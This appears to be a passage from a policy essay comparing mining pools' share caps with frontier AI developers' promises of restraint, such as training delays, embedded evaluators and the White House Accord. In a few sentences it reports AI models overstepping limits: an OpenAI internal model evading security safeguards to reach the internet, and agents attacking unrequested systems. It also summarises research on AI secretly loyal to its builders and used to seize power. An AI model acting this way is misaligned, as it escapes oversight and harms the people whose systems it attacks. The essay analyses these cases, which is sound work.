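### Pools that faced calls to shrink

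Some operators could have used these methods but, as far as anyone knows, either took more direct steps or did nothing. BTC Guild had reached 46 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate by April 2013, a year before GHash.IO reached a majority, and its members had few good alternatives. Maxwell (2013) explained in *A mining pool at 46%*, a thread on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, that P2Pool, which has no central operator, worked badly with the newest mining machines and had not grown with the network.

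BTC Guild published a plan, which Tucker (2013) copied into the same thread. If the pool passed 40 percent of the network's computing power, it would raise its main fee from 5 to 7 percent, first for new members and later for existing ones. Above 45 percent, it would give members who used an outdated connection method no more than 24 hours before cutting them off. The pool expected this to remove about 15 percent of its own computing power, enough to take it from 46 to 39 percent of the network if those miners went elsewhere. If it passed 40 percent again, it would raise a second fee from 3 to 4 percent. The fees would come down once the pool had stayed below 40 percent for 72 hours.

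This was a much better promise than GHash.IO's. BTC Guild specified that it would measure its share over the last 2,016 blocks, which take about two weeks. For a pool with 40 percent, the standard deviation of the measured share over that period is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 2,016), or 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4 points over a single day. A few lucky hours could not have triggered the plan or excused a breach. The plan also required a sacrifice from the pool, because higher fees would send paying members to its rivals.

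By January 2014 BTC Guild had about 25 percent of the network, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Mining pool centralization crisis levels* (2014). The plan may have contributed to the decline, but GHash.IO had opened in the meantime and reached 40 percent, so competition could explain all of it. BTC Guild closed in June 2015 with less than 3 percent. It blamed the cost of running a shrinking pool and New York's new licensing rules for cryptocurrency businesses.

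MineXMR, a Monero mining pool, had a similar problem. In February 2022 it had 49 percent of the hashrate by its own figures. According to ForkLog's *Monero community alarmed by potential 51% attack risk on the network*, users asked it to stay below half, and its administrator replied that the pool had announced a higher fee and would keep watching the situation. Others called for a boycott. Warburton's *Monero Mining Pool Dominance Drops Dramatically Amid Concerns of 51% Attack* (2022) found that the pool's share fell from 48 to 37 percent within 24 hours.

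Monero's miners find about 720 blocks a day, so luck alone would rarely move a pool's daily share by more than about 4 points. Many miners must have left, whether because of the boycott or the fee. But the effect didn't last. MineXMR still had about 40 percent in August, when it announced that it would close, according to ForkLog's *Monero’s largest mining pool MineXMR to shut down*. It gave no reason, but its notice, quoted in AMBCrypto's *Monero’s MINEXMR fuels new debate with its latest transition proposal*, recommended that members move to Monero's version of P2Pool, which charges no fee. The operator then postponed the closure by a week, to 19 August, according to Hack Liberty's *Issue 133* (2022).

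An operator who gives up 40 percent of a network and sends the customers to a system that nobody runs has done more than any cap would require. The operator may have acted out of concern for Monero or because the pool had become more trouble than it was worth.

ViaBTC, a mining pool, seems to have promised nothing. In September 2023 it had just over half the hashrate of Zcash, another privacy currency, while the second-largest pool, F2Pool, had 18 percent. Blockworks' *Mining pool ViaBTC controls over 51% of Zcash hash rate* reported that ViaBTC did not immediately answer its questions. According to BlockTempo (2023), Coinbase and Zcash's developers spoke privately with the pool about spreading mining more widely.

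Zcash's users protected themselves instead, though nobody had observed an attack. Coinbase began waiting for 110 blocks before it accepted a deposit, which took about two and a half hours instead of 40 minutes. Defuse's *Mitigating 51% Attack Risk on the Zcash Network* (2023) explains that the longer wait helps because Zcash's software shuts down if a rival chain would replace 100 blocks or more, which gives developers time to step in. Defuse also urged miners to leave ViaBTC and argued that the pool would lose its customers on every other blockchain it served if it attacked Zcash.

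In November 2025, ViaBTC's *Explained* (2025) was still advertising the pool to medium-sized Zcash miners rather than discouraging new members. Foundry has since become a competitor, and Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026) describes Foundry's pool as a bet on demand from large institutions. ViaBTC's present share is uncertain. Its *Zcash hashrate pool distribution report September 2026* (2026) warns that a pool's share of blocks and its self-reported hashrate cover different periods and use different methods, and says that no verified breakdown by pool was available for the month. Anyone setting a cap on ViaBTC would have had to specify which figure counted.

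### What outsiders would have to see

A cap is meaningful only if outsiders can see who is able to make the decision it is meant to keep dispersed. 0xB10C could see this in Bitcoin because pools send their jobs to anyone who connects as a miner, but the method only works if the pools don't try to hide. The score used to measure similarity between pools' templates depends on the order of the payments as well as which ones are included, so a group could bring its score close to zero by moving a few payments around in each copy, while losing almost nothing in fees. A high score is therefore good evidence that two pools share a source, but a low score is only weak evidence that they are independent.

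Developers saw the same weakness in 2013. Some argued that BTC Guild could cheat only once, because its miners would notice and leave. Robert McKay replied in the mailing-list thread that outsiders identified a block's maker mainly by the internet address that first sent it out, and that the pool could send dishonest blocks from an address nobody knew. On Cardano, operators can likewise avoid Henin's methods by giving each pool a different name and server, so his count of operators with several pools is a minimum.

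Cardano's rule has one advantage over all the promises, which is that it applies to every pool and an operator can't suspend it when it becomes inconvenient. GHash.IO, by contrast, dropped its January precautions within months. But Cardano's software can only limit accounts, and one person can open as many accounts as they like. An operator knows which pools it owns, finances or supplies with templates, so it could promise to limit all of them together, which the software can't do. Outsiders could rely on such a promise only if somebody independent could inspect the operator's contracts and ownership records as well as its blocks.

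## What limits have frontier AI developers now promised?

Anthropic offered roughly this kind of inspection in September 2026, when it promised to let independent safety assessors work inside the company. By December it had also slowed parts of its research, OpenAI had proposed limits for the whole industry, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. The companies' statements mix actions already taken, promises, and requests to lawmakers and competitors. It is important to distinguish these because a company that asks for a law has not promised to follow its terms before it passes.

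### Anthropic's evaluators, delay and two-week wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI models had begun to speed up the work of building better AI models, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop training.

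Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, accepting embedded evaluators. These are assessors from an outside group, such as the research organisation METR, with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. The second step was to set common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and the third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Both depend on other companies and governments, and he noted that the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.

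Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of the two measures that essay added was a delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for the company's next model. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

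Anthropic delayed the training mainly to protect the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

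The delay probably slows AI less than this suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei could still be right about the commercial cost, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay hardly affects when anyone builds a dangerous one. But outsiders apparently learned of the November date only when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved it, so they cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready.

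Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only what the new model would have added. Suppose a new model would let them work 20 percent faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14 / 1.2, or about 11.7, days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. These small losses accumulate, because a delay in using each model also delays the development of the next. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He stressed that such estimates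 are very uncertain.

Amodei recommends that a future law require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. BNN Bloomberg took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors, as Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. A more charitable explanation is that a company waiting alone falls behind, while a law would delay its rivals too.

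The proposed law goes further than Anthropic's promises in other ways. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block a model's release, training, or use inside the company. Anthropic's measures are voluntary first steps that the company "hope[s] to formalize over time". They add to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules that tie safeguards to its models' capabilities.

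Amodei's most sweeping statement is that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise depends on what the company believes, so nobody outside could show that the company had broken it.

### OpenAI's pause and its proposed limits

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. One of its internal models had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is good evidence that the company will accept a competitive disadvantage after an accident, but it does not oblige the company to pause again.

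OpenAI published its proposal for the future on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They said every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. Like Amodei's promise to stop, it lets the company judge when the condition applies.

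The practical part of the proposal has two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggest only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

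Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses all this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a document meant to start a negotiation, but it is accurate about the present, because nobody has set a limit that OpenAI could break. The American aid promise in Schelling's example had the same weakness.

OpenAI's chief scientist has at least suggested a unit of measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text, because most methods for improving AI draw on the intelligence that models gain from learning to predict it.

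A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Take a passage of *N* tokens, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. Its perplexity is

exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ], summed over all *N* tokens

If the model gave the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would limit intelligence by agreeing not to train a model whose perplexity fell below a set level.

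Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, but one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 50. A perplexity of 4 for the first model would then correspond to 16 for the second, because 4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰. The companies could correct for differences in tokenization by measuring perplexity per character, but they would still have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen.

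A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, while companies also improve models through further training and by letting them reason longer before answering. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. OpenAI changed its tokens between the two models, which may slightly skew the comparison, but the gap in ability is much too large for that to explain.

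Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and a cap would push companies to work harder on whatever it did not limit. Mining pools could similarly grow through templates that a count of block tags would miss.

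With the proposal, Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity scores, even though he acknowledged that competitors would learn from them where the company stood. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its scores too, or to name a better measure if it disagreed with using perplexity.

### The White House Accord

Six companies made a joint promise on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with Brockman of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

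1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

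The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Altman has since said that a discussion of perplexity could help them do so.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told AI companies to police themselves. Its signatories committed to its measures but accepted that laws might eventually replace it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

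The board committee matters because managers can ignore an internal safety team. Basu also reports that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors could have heard those warnings directly, but whether it acted on them would have depended on its members.

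Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and raises a similar question about the outside auditors, asking who audits them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain if companies had to use them. Still, the question is fair, because an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

### How the promises answer the six questions

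The table puts the six questions from the theory of credible commitment to each promise. It leaves out OpenAI's pause, which is over.

| Question | Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait | OpenAI's proposed limits | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it measurable? | Their presence is, but "employee-like" access is vague | The date is, but not whether progress is satisfactory | The days are, but not what "advances the frontier" | Not until somebody sets a number | The existence of each layer is, but not its quality |
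| Can the promiser control it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for its own models | Yes |
| Who can see a breach? | The evaluators | Staff and evaluators | Staff and evaluators | Nobody chosen yet | Auditors and directors |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation | No penalty proposed | Reputation |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | There is no limit to change yet | Each signatory can stop complying |
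| What do rivals do? | The other signatories of the Accord have agreed to outside auditors or evaluators | No known equivalent | No known equivalent | OpenAI wants all of them to join | Six large American companies have signed |

Evaluators make Anthropic's other promises easier to check, since part of their job is to verify that the company keeps its commitments. In the earlier calculation, this raises *d*, the chance that outsiders catch a breach. But if customers don't care whether Anthropic waited 14 days or three, the company loses close to nothing from a breach, so better detection makes almost no difference.

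Amodei's best answer is that employees care whether a company acts responsibly. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting the practice. If he is right, a company that broke its promises would lose people it badly needs, and other companies would adopt good promises without a law requiring them to. The evidence is his own account, though, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise these practices because they want the job.

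The promises are also easier to keep because they require little. A company that would gain two or three days by skipping the wait has only a weak reason to cheat, so even a small loss of reputation could deter it. A 90-day wait would do more good, but deterring companies from skipping it would require a much larger penalty.

Deciding when the 14-day rule applies may be harder for Anthropic than following it. The company has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a series of modest updates might together amount to a new model even if none would count on its own. It also has to decide which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities, since an engineer who uses the new model to fix a safety monitor may also speed up the next training run. Evaluators could question these decisions, but they would need clearer definitions than the company has announced.

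The caps that GHash.IO and the five small staking services accepted on Bitcoin and Ethereum required no sacrifice at the time. Anthropic's measures compare well in this respect, since its delay has already begun and the wait will apply to its next frontier model. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the blockchain caps, because it would restrain a kind of AI that the company has not yet built. The proposal also lets the limits loosen over time, which gives companies a reason to argue that their safeguards have improved whenever a limit starts to cost them money.

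### Do these promises limit power or only pace?

A developer could keep all these promises and still end up with most of the world's AI users. The training delay and the 14-day wait restrict when Anthropic may do certain things. The wait counts as a narrow control limit, but it does not affect how large the company becomes. The evaluators' stated job is to verify, report and assess, not to stop training runs. The Accord's board committee may restrain a company's executives, but the company keeps its power.

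OpenAI's limits would apply to models relative to people, not to companies relative to each other. Two developers whose models have the same perplexity can differ greatly in power if one has ten times as many chips and can run ten times as many copies. A shared ceiling might reduce a leader's advantage by giving others time to catch up. It might also protect a leader with more chips and customers, because a newcomer could no longer overtake it by building a better model.

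Some of what Amodei asks of lawmakers would limit power directly. If a government agency could block a training run, Anthropic would no longer decide alone what to build. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as also opposing a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones, and as wanting AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Posner and Vermeule recommended similar behaviour to a well-meaning president, although they suggested strict liability, which applies even without fault. A chief executive who wanted unchecked power would have little reason to ask for such laws, but asking gives up little until Congress passes them.

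*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what a developer would have to promise. It examines how a few people, possibly the heads of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that would obey. People in charge of an AI project could build systems that pass every security test but are secretly loyal to them. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

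Davidson and colleagues ask developers to write and enforce rules against using AI to concentrate power illegitimately, to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Anthropic has such a rule in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, which instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is perhaps the closest any of these companies has come to limiting its own power. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude to follow it, and it could train another model without that instruction.

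Embedded evaluators could help with the audits because they are supposed to examine how Anthropic trains its models, which is where somebody would have to plant a secret loyalty. Amodei describes their task as checking safety and alignment in general, so whether they look for loyalty to the company's leaders would depend on their agreement with Anthropic.

None of the new promises does much to limit developers' exclusive access to their unreleased models. The 14-day wait covers only research meant to make later models more capable, so Anthropic's leaders could still use an unreleased model during those two weeks to plan strategy or search for security flaws. Withholding a dangerous model from the public can also prolong the developer's exclusive access. The developer could reduce this conflict between caution and wider access by giving outside researchers and government defenders early access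 without releasing the model to everyone.

No frontier developer appears to have promised to cap its share of computing power, revenue or users. OpenAI has acknowledged the danger of concentrated power. In April 2026 Altman described two possible futures in *Our principles* (2026), and TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes him as saying that either "a small handful of companies" will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also rejects a future in which a few companies, governments or individuals have most of the power. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes competition as the remedy, so the company is relying on its rivals to keep it in check and has not promised to stop growing if they fall behind.

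Lifland's group has proposed caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. According to Lifland, Amodei sees less promise in such caps than in blocking models that reach a capability threshold without better safeguards. A research cap would not limit how many customers a company could serve.

A shared size cap would also face a legal obstacle, because a court might well treat an agreement between competitors to limit their market shares as a cartel, even if it was meant to serve the public. The companies would need a government's permission. A single company could cap its own share without permission, as GHash.IO did.

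Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason to stay in the lead. Amodei hopes to improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy the leader's good practices, and he says this works better for a company that is ahead. This resembles the displacement argument of Lido's defenders. Mowshowitz objects that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build it faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension, and adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still improve others' practices, though less powerfully. This implies that Anthropic could give up its lead and still pursue the strategy.

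## Which earlier AI promises of restraint were kept, weakened or dropped?

When OpenAI was a nonprofit research group with little to lose, it promised to stop competing if a safer project was about to build AGI first. Promises that old are a better guide to how AI developers behave than promises made in autumn 2026, because the companies have had years to regret them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

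OpenAI promised restraint in its 2018 charter, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

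OpenAI repeated the idea when it began to take investors' money. It wrote in the announcement of its for-profit arm that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if its investors received nothing (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI's board would have decided whether to stop competing, and it could also rewrite the charter. Nobody outside had a say in whether a rival shared OpenAI's values or was close to AGI, so a board that wanted to keep competing could always decide that the rival fell short. By late 2026, Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees had founded it with safety as its stated purpose, and its best model was about level with OpenAI's. OpenAI kept competing, and could reasonably argue that a rival with a comparable model was not necessarily about to reach AGI first. The promise probably counts as never tested, but its wording is so loose that outsiders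 can't tell whether the condition never arose or the company ignored it.

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, none of which mentions stepping aside for a safer project. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to work at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the step-aside clause intact, and OpenAI had by then promised two state governments that it would keep using the charter. But Altman had also promised to be open about how and why the company's principles change, and he gave no reason for leaving this one out.

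### The cap on investors' profits

OpenAI capped what investors in its for-profit arm could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and negotiated each cap separately.

OpenAI's profit cap was meant to change the company's incentives and did not limit its size. Shepsle would have called this a motivational commitment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

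OpenAI had left itself room to change the arrangement. Its 2019 announcement said the company was committed "legally and personally" to its mission but might update the implementation as the world changed. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become about 620 times after a decade.

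The company then dropped the cap. In a letter to employees published in May (OpenAI, 2025), Altman announced a normal structure in which everyone has stock. He argued that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions.

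Altman's first reason for removing the cap is weaker than it looks. If competition holds OpenAI's profits down, few investors will make 100 times their money, so removing the cap is worth little. It is worth a lot only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the situation the cap was designed for. The need for money is a better reason, since investors who disliked the cap could buy uncapped shares in a rival.

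The timing also suggests that the cap had started to matter. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) puts the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025. That was 26 percent of the company, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Ignoring dilution from later investors, anyone who had invested at a valuation below $5 billion would by then have made 100 times their money on paper.

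The nonprofit received its 26 percent in place of the profits above the cap. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let *W* be the total value that OpenAI eventually has to share out, and *C* the most that all its capped investors could have received. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received *W* − *C*, once *W* was larger than *C*. Under the new ones it gets 0.26 × *W*. The two are equal when

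*W* = *C* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × *C*

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $200 billion under the old rules and $312 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new arrangement is therefore better for the public if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if it comes to dominate the economy.

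This leaves out a small stake the nonprofit already had and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the caps, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the change, adds that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

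### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's first plan, of December 2024, would have gone much further by making the nonprofit a separate charity working on health, education and science, with no control over the business. But OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that October, after both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object.

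| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| What can the nonprofit do? | Manage the business | Vote as a minority shareholder | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and halt releases |
| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
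| Who gets profits above the cap? | The nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Does the stop-and-assist clause survive? | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, in the charter |

Some of these conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are stricter than anything OpenAI had offered on its own. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also use the charter's principles to carry out its mission.

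OpenAI cannot end the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on its own. Both sides must consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute. The company must also report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year.

The stop-and-assist clause has less protection. Not For Private Gain points out that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but the agreement doesn't mention notice of changes to the charter. Delaware must get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include changes to the charter. Even where notice is required, it only gives an attorney general time to go to court.

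The nonprofit's control is also less secure than it sounds, because it depends on a special class of shares that the nonprofit's own board may give up. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. At first all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within days.

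Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its word. The attorneys general obtained more because they acted before the restructuring was complete, while OpenAI still needed something from them.

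### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise began with staff opposition to its 2018 work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. According to Fortune (2026), several employees resigned in protest and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Google then published a list of AI applications it would not design or deploy. The list included weapons and anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

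The same post promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and Google's management could do this without asking anyone. In February 2025, management removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) quotes the explanation by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

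This is a serious argument for helping democratic governments with defence, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the old principles already allowed a good deal of military work. It might justify building weapons for a democracy that would otherwise face better-armed enemies. It is harder to see why that democracy would need surveillance that breaks international norms.

Google removed the pledge after more than six years, well before signing the contract that would have been hardest to reconcile with it. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, but this time management didn't give way. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so if Google had refused, it would have lost the work and the Pentagon would still have had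 the technology.

The Next Web quotes a sentence in the contract under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". Like GHash.IO's statement that it was "not aiming" to exceed 39.99 percent, this wording expresses an intention, and it doesn't specify who decides what oversight is appropriate. Google still shows some restraint, and withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, but it no longer has a public promise to refuse such work.

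### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closer to a promise to stop than any other company's rules. It sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. If a model reached a new level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

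Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the company's trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 added a wider exception, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

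Anthropic followed its policy in May 2025, when it released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with the stricter safeguards of the third level because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, however, it had made the policy easier to keep by narrowing that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

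In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expects a delay if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It promised instead to publish a plan for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be no safer.

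Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a less familiar reason for it. The old policy, he said, had created pressure to declare models below the dangerous thresholds, because finding a model above one could have forced a pause. This pressure can affect even honest testers, because tests for dangerous capabilities often give ambiguous results that somebody has to interpret. An interpretation that lets work continue will tend to look more persuasive than one that stops the company.

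This fits poorly with the theory of commitment, in which a larger penalty usually makes a promise stronger. Here the penalty followed from an honest finding that the threshold had been crossed, so increasing it gave Anthropic a stronger reason to obey the rule once it applied, but also a stronger reason to conclude that it didn't apply.

Anthropic applied the stricter level to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model required it. This seems to be only weak evidence against Karnofsky, because the safeguards were ready by then. The cautious finding added expense and inconvenience but didn't stop training. The pressure against such a finding would have been greatest at a later level, for which nobody knew how to build the safeguards in time.

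His explanation is a good reason to change the policy, but not necessarily in the way Anthropic did. The company could have kept its promise to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the biased judgement but not the competition, which suggests competition was the main reason for dropping the promise. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 shows that it will still stop some work unilaterally, but only for weeks and on terms it sets at the time.

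### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

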